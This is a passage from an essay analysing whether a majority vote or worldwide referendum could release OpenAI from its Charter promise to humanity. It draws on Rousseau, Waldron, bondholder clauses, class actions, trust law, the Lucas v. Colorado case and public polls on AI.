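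It is awkward for states too, because hardly anyone alive has signed a social contract. In the chapter *Voting*, Rousseau answers that people who oppose the contract when it is made are not part of it, and that once the state exists, living there counts as consent. David Hume had already mocked this kind of argument in 1748 by comparing such a resident to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Rousseau's solution might still work for someone in Strasbourg who could easily move to Germany, but it can't work for humanity, because Victor has nowhere else to live.

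Rousseau also suggests that the graver the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, while an urgent question may have to be settled by a majority of one. Releasing a company from a promise to all of humanity would be grave and probably not urgent, so on his view it would need a very large majority. But his advice on the size of the majority is for people who already share a voting rule. If the street has no power to cancel Victor's €50 loan, raising the vote from 51% to 99% doesn't give it that power.

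### Majority rule as fair treatment

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a more recent defence of majority rule, one that doesn't depend on anyone having agreed to it. He argues that people who have to act together, but disagree about what to do, show one another respect by voting. A majority decision gives each person's view the most weight it can have if everyone's view counts equally. A veto lets one person's view outweigh all the others, so on this argument Victor is the one who refuses to treat people as equals.

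The mathematician Kenneth May made this idea precise in 1952. He proved that, when there are two options, simple majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions. The method must always produce a result, even if the result is a tie, and it must treat all voters alike and both options alike. If the vote is tied and one person changes sides, that person's new side must win. A rule that everyone must agree to a release doesn't treat both options alike, because it favours keeping the promise.

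This is a good argument for letting the village vote on where to build a footbridge, because the bridge can go in only one place and no household has a prior right to choose. But a promise is supposed to favour one option. When Maya promised Tom that she would drive his father, she gave Tom a claim that would last until he gave it up. A procedure that was neutral between his keeping and losing that claim would treat him as if she had promised him nothing.

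Suppose 199 households vote to cancel what the village owes its baker for last month's bread. Even if the procedure is perfectly fair, and they count his vote equally, let him speak first and hold a recount when he asks, the decision isn't theirs to make. People can use a fair procedure to settle questions that are theirs to decide together, but using one doesn't turn an individual's claim into such a question.

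Waldron's defenders could reply that OpenAI's promise isn't like a baker's bill. If the company changes course, it does so for everybody, so either Victor or the others must fail to get their way. This is true, and is probably the best reason for giving majorities some say. But people can each have a separate claim to the same shared outcome. If a firm promises every household in a village that it will make the village prosperous, and all but one release it, it still owes the last household what it promised. Suppose instead that a landowner has promised a neighbour not to build on a field where the village badly needs a hospital. The government may be entitled to override the neighbour's right and pay compensation, but in doing so it accepts that the neighbour had a right. A parliament could similarly forbid OpenAI to do what it had promised. The company would then have an excuse for breaking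 its promise, but Victor would not have released it.

Another danger is that a company could buy the majority's votes. Suppose OpenAI owes each of 8.3 billion people something worth €1,000, and offers €1,500 to just over half of them if they vote to release it from its promise to everyone. It would pay about €6.2 trillion to escape obligations worth €8.3 trillion. Each person who took the money would be €500 better off, and everyone else would lose €1,000. If the company needed everyone's consent, it would have to offer each person at least as much as it owed them, so it would save nothing.

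Medieval church lawyers had a partial remedy for bad majorities. Condorelli explains that a majority in a cathedral chapter prevailed only if it was also the "sounder part", so a minority with better reasons could win. The islanders whom a company's new plan leaves out might well be the sounder part of humanity. But this system needs a superior to judge whose reasons are better, and humanity has none. The cardinals had none either when they elected a pope, so from 1179 the Church required a two-thirds majority for that election instead.

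### One hundred bondholders

People with separate claims can agree in advance to be bound by a majority, and lenders often do. Suppose a company in financial trouble owes 100 bondholders €1,000 each and asks them to accept €600 each. Eighty vote in favour and 20 against.

| What the bonds provide | What the company owes after the vote |
|---|---|
| A 75% majority can cut the debt for everyone | €60,000, or €600 to each of the 100 |
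| Each holder can give up only their own money | €68,000, or €600 to each of the 80 and €1,000 to each of the 20 |
| No cut takes effect unless all 100 agree | €100,000 |

The middle row assumes that the 80 meant to give up the money even if others refused.

Suppose the company can pay €66,000 but would raise only €40,000 for its creditors in bankruptcy. With the majority clause, it survives and each bondholder gets €600. If each holder can give up only their own money, the company still owes €68,000 and goes bankrupt. The creditors then get about 59 cents for every euro they are still owed, or €588 for each holder who refused and €353 for each who agreed. All 100 would have done better if the 80 had been able to bind the 20.

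But none of the 20 could have saved the company alone, because it would still have owed €67,600 if one of them had given way. Each also had a reason to hope that others would give way, since the company could have paid those who refused in full if there had been no more than 15 of them. Lenders who understand this before they lend may well prefer bonds with a majority clause, since they don't yet know whether they will be among the 80 or the 20. Anyone who dislikes the clause can buy something else, so everyone who buys the bond agrees to be bound by the majority, which is Rousseau's unanimity "on one occasion".

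American law still restricts such clauses. Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, the 80 could not reduce what the 20 are owed outside bankruptcy on most bonds that American companies sell to the public. Congress was worried that company insiders might buy up bonds and outvote ordinary investors. But in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled in *Marblegate* that the Act protects a holder's legal right to payment, not the practical ability to collect. A company that ran colleges had moved almost all its assets to a new subsidiary with the agreement of most of its creditors, and those who refused would have kept a claim against a company with almost nothing left. An AI company could do something similar by moving its models to another entity while its mission stayed with the original one.

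Even where a majority clause exists, a majority can misuse it. In 2010 Anglo Irish Bank offered some of its bondholders new bonds worth a fifth of the old ones. To get them, bondholders had to vote to let the bank buy out, for almost nothing, anyone who refused the offer. An investment fund called Assénagon, which had refused, received €170 for bonds with a face value of €17 million. An English judge ruled in 2012 that this was an abuse, because a majority must use its power in good faith for the benefit of all the bondholders. The bank had made people vote against others to protect themselves, and OpenAI would be doing something similar if it paid half of humanity to give up the other half's claims.

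Bondholders are sometimes bound by a majority rule they never accepted. Most of Greece's government bonds had no majority clause when the country ran out of money. In February 2012 its parliament added one to the bonds governed by Greek law, allowing holders of two thirds of the debt represented in the vote to bind the rest. Greece could not do this to bonds governed by foreign law, and it paid in full some of the holders who refused. More than 6,000 small investors took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2016 the court held that Greece had interfered with their property, but that the crisis justified it.

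That judgment is more useful to an AI company's critics than to the company. The court treated the small investors as people whose rights the state had overridden for a good enough reason, not as people who had consented because most of the others had. Also, a parliament with authority over Greek law added the clause, which is roughly what Hobbes meant by an institution. OpenAI's Charter has no majority clause, and there is no world parliament to add one.

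### People who never answer

A majority of bondholders can be sure that the others were notified by letter. But if OpenAI asked humanity to release it from its promise, most people would never answer, and many would never learn that it had asked. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of many with similar complaints, and a settlement can end the claims even of members who never responded to or heard of the case.

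The courts allow this only under certain conditions. Members must normally get the best practicable notice, and if they are claiming money they must be able to opt out. The people who act for them must have no serious conflict of interest, and a judge must find the settlement fair. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court approved a class of about 28,000 people who were owed royalties on natural gas. Another 3,400 had opted out. A further 1,500 were left out because their notices could not be delivered, and they kept their claims. If OpenAI followed this example, its promise would still be owed to everyone it could not find.

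Notice isn't much use to people who can't yet know what is at stake. *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a settlement for people who had been exposed to asbestos, many of whom were still healthy. Those already ill wanted generous payments at once, while the healthy needed the money to last for decades in case they fell ill. The Supreme Court refused to let the same representatives bargain for both groups. It also doubted that any notice could be adequate for people who might not know they had been exposed. People alive today and people born in 2100 could have a similar conflict over AI if one plan brought cheap medicine now and another brought a smaller risk of disaster later.

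The 3,400 could opt out because their case was about royalties, which the gas company can pay to one person and not another. But if a court order would protect everyone or no one, such as an order to desegregate a school, American law lets a class action go ahead without giving members a right to opt out. Safe AI is more like desegregation than royalties, so a class action over it might well bind Victor against his will.

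But the court would bind him, not the majority. Members of a class don't vote on a settlement, and a judge can reject one that nearly everybody likes or approve one that many people hate. Class actions therefore show that people can lose a claim without agreeing to give it up, provided a court with authority over them makes sure somebody has looked after their interests. They don't support the idea that a majority can take the claim away.

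### Ending a trust

OpenAI called its duty to humanity "fiduciary", so the law of trusts may be the fairest comparison. In England the beneficiaries of a private trust can end it and take the property if they are all adults of sound mind and are together entitled to all of it. This rule comes from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), in which a young man asked at 21 for shares that his benefactor had wanted him to receive at 25. The court let him have them.

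The rule requires unanimity. If nine of ten beneficiaries want to end the trust and the tenth doesn't, the trust continues. If the tenth is a baby or hasn't been born, a court can consent on their behalf under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, but normally only if the change benefits them. The court can't consent for an adult who refuses. A judge with similar powers over OpenAI's promise could consent for the two billion people under 15 and for future generations, but not for Victor.

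Many American courts are stricter. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts father left his son money to be paid in stages, the last when the son turned 30. The son was the only beneficiary and wanted it all sooner. The court refused because the father was entitled to make him wait. So if OpenAI's promise was a trust, and its donors meant the purpose to last even if people changed their minds, a unanimous vote of humanity might not be enough to release it, and a majority vote would be even less likely to succeed.

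### When a majority binds

In none of these cases does a majority bind people merely because it is larger. The arguments and the legal comparisons suggest four conditions for a majority to release a promise on behalf of those who disagree:

- **Authority:** the people it binds have accepted majority rule, or someone with authority over them has imposed it.
- **Scope:** the rule covers giving up the promise, and not just managing or enforcing it.
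- **Notice and representation:** people have a fair chance to vote, and somebody without a conflict of interest acts for those who can't.
- **Good faith:** the majority gives up for itself what it gives up for others, and the promisor hasn't paid it to do so at their expense.

A majority, like a representative, has no power to release anyone if it lacks authority or if the release falls outside the scope of that authority. If it has the power but gave no proper notice or acted in bad faith, there is a good case for setting the release aside, as the English judge did for Assénagon.

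If OpenAI owes its promise to each person separately, a majority lacks the authority to release it from what it owes everyone. Victor never agreed that others could give up his claim, and the promise has no clause that lets them. A company making such a promise for the first time could include one, for instance by allowing two thirds of the world's adults to end the promise. Victor's claim would then resemble the cathedral canon's income, which belonged to the canon but was never wholly safe from his colleagues. Victor would have little reason to complain, because the company would not have taken back anything it had given him.

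On the collective reading, a majority also lacks the authority to release the promise, though that authority would be easier to supply than on the distributive reading. Majority vote is the obvious way for humanity to decide, and even canon law makes it the default for a college. But canon law counts a group as a college only if its members determine what it does by taking part in its decisions, according to law and the group's own statutes, and humanity has no statutes. Locke's argument fails for the same reason, because he needs people to have formed one body before the greater part of it can move the rest. If humanity ever acquired a common assembly with the power to give up its claims, a majority vote there would be humanity's own act, and Victor would have no separate claim left to insist on.

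The joint reading does not favour majorities, even though it says people hold the promise together. An argument by the sixteenth-century theologian Jacques Almain shows why. According to Retallick, Almain thought that a church council was nothing more than the people in it, as the joint reading says of humanity. Almain argued that if a council excommunicated a pope, only the people who had passed the sentence could lift it, unless the pope was dying. Retallick takes this to mean that all of them had to agree, and that a later council with different members could not lift it. If a group is nothing more than its members, a majority can speak only for itself, so joint holders would need everyone's agreement before they could adopt majority rule.

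If the mission has no promisee, there is no claim for a majority to release, and a vote could only advise OpenAI. Canon 127 has a sensible rule for advice. A superior who must consult certain people, but doesn't need their consent, isn't bound by their advice, even if it is unanimous. But the superior should have an overriding reason to go against it, especially when they all agree.

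## What a worldwide referendum could release

If OpenAI asked every adult on Earth to vote on releasing it from its mission, the organisers would have to decide what to ask, who may vote, how many yes votes are enough and what to tell people beforehand. Each choice would suit some views of who is owed the promise better than others.

### Designing the vote

| Who holds the promise | A suitable question | Who should vote | What counts as success |
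|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | "Do you release OpenAI from what it owes you?" | Everyone, with guardians voting for children | No threshold, because each yes gives up one claim |
| Humanity as one body | "Should humanity release OpenAI?" | Adults, as in most elections | A majority, perhaps a large one, if humanity has agreed to decide that way |
| People jointly | "Do you join everyone else in releasing OpenAI?" | Everyone, with guardians voting for children | A yes from everybody |
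| No one | "Should OpenAI change its mission?" | Anyone whose advice OpenAI wants | Nothing, because the result is only advice |

Amina might well answer the first two questions differently. She might think that humanity would do better if OpenAI were free to change its plan, but keep her own claim in case the new plan leaves her out. If the organisers asked only the second question, OpenAI would not find out whether she had released it from that claim.

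Voters would also need to know what OpenAI wants to stop doing and what it would do instead. It might want to abandon the whole mission, or only the Charter's pledge to assist a rival that is about to build AGI. Many people might agree to release it from the pledge but not from the mission.

If the promise is owed to each person, OpenAI's own employees could vote in the referendum, since each would give up only their own claim. If it is owed to humanity as one body, they would be helping to decide for everyone while their own money was at stake, so there would be a case for excluding them.

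Most democracies use a secret ballot. On the distributive reading, this is a problem because OpenAI would learn how many people had released it from the promise, but not which ones. If Amina later complained that the company had broken its word to her, it couldn't show that she had voted yes. Signed ballots would solve this, but they would let governments, employers and OpenAI see how people had voted and punish or reward them for it. On the collective reading, humanity gives a single answer, and nobody needs to know who supported it.

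Even writing a question that everyone understood would be hard. Gallup has been asking about AI in more than 140 countries, and Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy for people in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much. On the collective reading, a vote could perhaps still count despite some confusion, as national elections do. But on the distributive reading, each release depends on what that voter understood, so a voter who misunderstood the question would not have released anyone from the promise.

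### Counting the yes votes

About 29% of the world's 8.3 billion people are young, according to IPS News, which uses UN data. That share is consistent with defining "young" as under 18, since about 24% of people are under 15, and it leaves about 5.9 billion adults.

The share of humanity that votes yes is *a* × *t* × *y*, where *a* is the share of people who are adults, *t* is the turnout and *y* is the share of voters who say yes. With adults at 71% of humanity, a turnout of 60% and a yes vote of 51%, this is 0.71 × 0.60 × 0.51, or about 22%.

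| Turnout | Yes vote | People who vote yes | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51% | 1.8 billion | 22% |
| 60% | Two thirds | 2.4 billion | 28% |
| 60% | 100% | 3.5 billion | 43% |
| 100% | 51% | 3.0 billion | 36% |
| 100% | Two thirds | 3.9 billion | 47% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.9 billion | 71% |

In the first row, yes wins by 1.8 billion votes to 1.7 billion, but about 2.4 billion adults don't vote and another 2.4 billion people are too young to. On the distributive reading, OpenAI would still owe its promise to 6.5 billion people, because not voting does not release it.

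A two-thirds threshold would require about 550 million more yes votes at the same turnout, but the total would still be well under a third of humanity. At a turnout of 60%, the yes voters would be a minority of humanity even if nobody voted no. A high threshold would show that the voters broadly agreed, but not that most people had given up anything.

People not yet born can't vote. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, more people will be born in the next 14 years than voted yes in the first row. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Most people alive then will have been unborn or too young to vote in 2026.

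The organisers might also require a majority in every country. This would affect who can block the release more than how many people have to support it. If 51% said yes in each country on a turnout of 60%, the yes voters would still be 22% of humanity. But if 7,000 of Nauru's 12,000 people are adults and 4,200 of them vote, 2,100 no votes there would block the release despite 1.8 billion yes votes elsewhere. If each of the UN's 193 member states independently had a 95% chance of voting yes, the chance that all of them did would be 0.95^193, or about one in 20,000.

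Such a rule treats humanity as a body made up of countries, much as the seabed treaty does. If the islanders whom OpenAI's new plan leaves out lived on an island that was its own country, the rule would protect them, but it would not if their island were a small part of Indonesia.

### A plan that won in every county

In 1962 Colorado voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that changed how they elected their legislature. It passed by 305,700 votes to 172,725 and won in every county. Districts for the lower house would have roughly equal populations, but counties with 33.2% of the state's people would elect a majority of the Senate. Some voters from the Denver area sued because their votes for the Senate would count for less than rural votes. A federal district court ruled against them by two judges to one, stressing that the electorate had made its choice.

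The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado* (1964). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that even a majority of the state's voters could not deny an individual the right to an equally weighted vote. He quoted the court's earlier statement that fundamental rights "depend on the outcome of no elections". Most voters in Denver had supported the plan too, but they couldn't give up their neighbours' right to an equal vote. If OpenAI's promise works the same way, winning a referendum in every country would not release the company from it.

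Warren also doubted that the voters had made a clear choice. The rival amendment would have based both houses on population, but each voter in Denver would still have had to choose eight senators and 17 representatives from a long ballot. People who wanted shorter ballots might have voted for unequal districts to get them. OpenAI could make a referendum's result unclear in the same way if it combined the release with something popular, such as free access to its best model. Justice Tom Clark answered in a dissent that 8% of Colorado's voters could have forced a vote on another option if they wanted one, but the world's voters have no such procedure.

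A claim based on a promise is only partly like a constitutional right. Both can belong to individuals, and neither disappears just because other people want it to. But a constitutional right often exists to protect people from majorities, while a promise protects the promisee from the promisor's change of mind. A promisee can also release the promisor, whereas a Denver voter who didn't mind being outweighed could not make the unequal districts lawful by consenting to them. An equal vote also probably matters more to most people than a company's promise to benefit them, so overriding it should require a stronger reason.

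The promise is in one respect harder to remove than a constitutional right, because OpenAI's Charter has no equivalent to the US Constitution's amendment procedure. A large enough majority of Americans could abolish even the right that Warren upheld, normally with the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states.

*Lucas* also depends on the right belonging to each voter, and people dispute whether OpenAI's promise belongs to each person in the same way. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with Clark, wrote that the case had nothing to do with denying anyone's right to vote. He argued that the Constitution gave nobody a right to equal districts, not that a majority could waive an individual's right. Someone who thinks humanity holds OpenAI's promise as one body could accept *Lucas* but deny that it applies, because on that view Victor has no individual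 right for the majority to take away.

### What people have told pollsters

Some campaigners want public agreement to be a condition of building the most powerful AI. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

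Buy-in is weaker than release. A family can buy into a plan to move house even if one of the children still objects. The Statement gives no test for buy-in, so supporters could reasonably disagree about whether it requires a referendum or just a series of favourable polls. Its signatories are about one in every 166,000 people worldwide, and they were speaking for themselves.

Polls mostly find that Americans want more caution about AI. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, but other pollsters have found similar unease. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's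 NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

The answers depend a good deal on the options. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, found that most preferred safety measures to either a ban or no regulation. These results are compatible, since someone can dislike what companies are doing and still prefer strict rules to a ban. A referendum that offered only "release" and "don't release" would hide the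 same kind of middle position.

Americans are also only about 4% of humanity, and people elsewhere often feel differently. In 34 of 37 countries that Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than felt negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that worry is high in Western countries. A Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, published the same month, sounds much gloomier. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about both jobs and inequality. The pessimism about jobs is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

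People can like AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common and often occurred in the same people. How people with both feelings would vote might depend on which one the question brought to mind.

A Politico poll came closer to measuring what people think should happen next. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, between 45% and 51% of people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States wanted to slow AI down, while between 31% and 40% wanted more powerful models. Even in these mostly worried countries, neither side had a large majority.

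These poll results don't show who has released OpenAI from its promise. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want to hold the company to its mission or might never have heard of it. The pollsters asked for opinions, and people don't give up a claim by expressing an opinion. If Tom told a pollster on Thursday that busy people should be let off their promises, Maya would still have to drive his father to the hospital on Friday.

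Even with a better question, a poll couldn't release OpenAI from its promise on everyone's behalf. Suppose a pollster asked 2,140 people whether they would release OpenAI, and 90% said yes. Their answers could be used to estimate what everyone else thinks, but none of them has authority to act for anyone else. A sample of a million would reduce the margin of error, but it wouldn't give the respondents any more authority. OpenAI would still have to ask everybody, even if it could predict the result fairly well.

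### Asking the public to write the rules

Poll respondents usually answer questions someone else wrote, but in a public deliberation people can propose their own ideas or discuss them before deciding. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried a version of this by asking 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, which left 275, and used the most widely accepted ones to train a model. It showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

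The researchers used people's votes to sort them into two groups with different opinions. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group likely to agree with it by the share of the other, and chose statements by this score rather than by total votes. The cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, 73% of people support it overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29, and fails. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81 and passes.

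This method would make it harder for most of humanity to outvote the islanders, if the islanders formed their own group. It wouldn't protect Victor, because one person is too few to be noticed as a group. So the method is good for finding rules that most kinds of people can accept, but not for finding out whether everyone has released OpenAI from its promise.

The researchers also left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. That was sensible for writing a chatbot's rules. On the distributive reading, the organisers of a worldwide referendum couldn't do the same, since a farmer who has never heard of OpenAI has as strong a claim as anyone.

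On a larger scale, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would be more independent than the seabed authority, whose members are governments. But like a pollster's sample, the assembly could closely resemble humanity and still have no authority to give up anyone's claims.

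### Ballot measures in California

Campaigners in California proposed several ballot measures on AI for November 2026, at least one of them aimed at restructurings like OpenAI's. That measure covered organisations that are or were nonprofits, with more than $1 billion in assets and a stated mission of research for the benefit of humanity or the public good (Ballotpedia, *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*). Ballotpedia (2025) reported that the first draft would have created a board that could reverse nonprofit-to-for-profit conversions made since the start of 2024. The campaign published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people for money.

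*Initiative 25-0032A1* (2026), the California Attorney General's official summary of an amended version, describes a board of seven appointed members who could define such organisations' "ongoing charitable obligations". The California Secretary of State announced that supporters could start collecting signatures, and in March Ballotpedia still listed the measure as one that might reach the ballot.

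Its supporters wanted to hold OpenAI to its purpose, but a board that can define a company's obligations might define them loosely, and a future governor might appoint members who would. The board would then have considerable power over what the company had to do under California law, but no authority from people outside California, who make up more than 99% of humanity.

A second proposal would have created a commission to ensure that AI companies used their assets for their stated public benefit. Companies would have needed its approval before substantially expanding what their systems could do, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. A third, for an AI safety commission, did not reach the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

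OpenAI released its own ballot measure on safety rules for companion chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The measure was unrelated to OpenAI's mission, but it shows that an AI company can write the question it would like voters to answer. In a vote on releasing OpenAI from its promise, someone else should write the question.

### What a vote could do without releasing everyone

On the distributive reading, a yes vote could release OpenAI from what it owes that voter even if the referendum failed. But many voters wouldn't intend this, since they might be willing to give up their claims only if most people did the same. The organisers would have to state on the ballot whether a yes took effect by itself, only if the motion passed, or only if everybody agreed.

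Voters could also choose among ways of keeping the promise. Maya can take either of two roads to the hospital, so she can let Tom's father pick one without asking Tom. OpenAI has many such choices, such as whether to put more money into new medicines or into cheap access to its models. Because OpenAI is entitled to make these choices itself, it can let a majority make them without anyone having to give up a claim. But every option has to be a real way of keeping the promise. If the winning option left the islanders with nothing, OpenAI could not defend it as benefiting all of humanity just because it had won.

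Voters might instead authorise a representative to deal with OpenAI, with explicit power to release the company from its promise. Those who voted yes would have authorised the representative to act for them, but they probably could not authorise it to act for anyone else. Even so, if the representative were an elected body, its authority might grow as people who had voted no, or who were born later, used it and voted in its elections. States have gained much of their authority gradually in this way, and few began with everyone's consent.

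Finally, a vote could help OpenAI justify breaking its promise. If 95% of adults voted for a new plan after a long and fair debate, that would be strong evidence that the plan was good for most people, and relatively few would feel let down. A 51% vote on 60% turnout would be much weaker evidence. It would also matter whether those who voted no stood to lose much, as the islanders would.

OpenAI would be taking a risk by holding a referendum. It has said that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes, so if voters refused to release it from its mission, it could hardly abandon the mission anyway and claim that people wanted it to.
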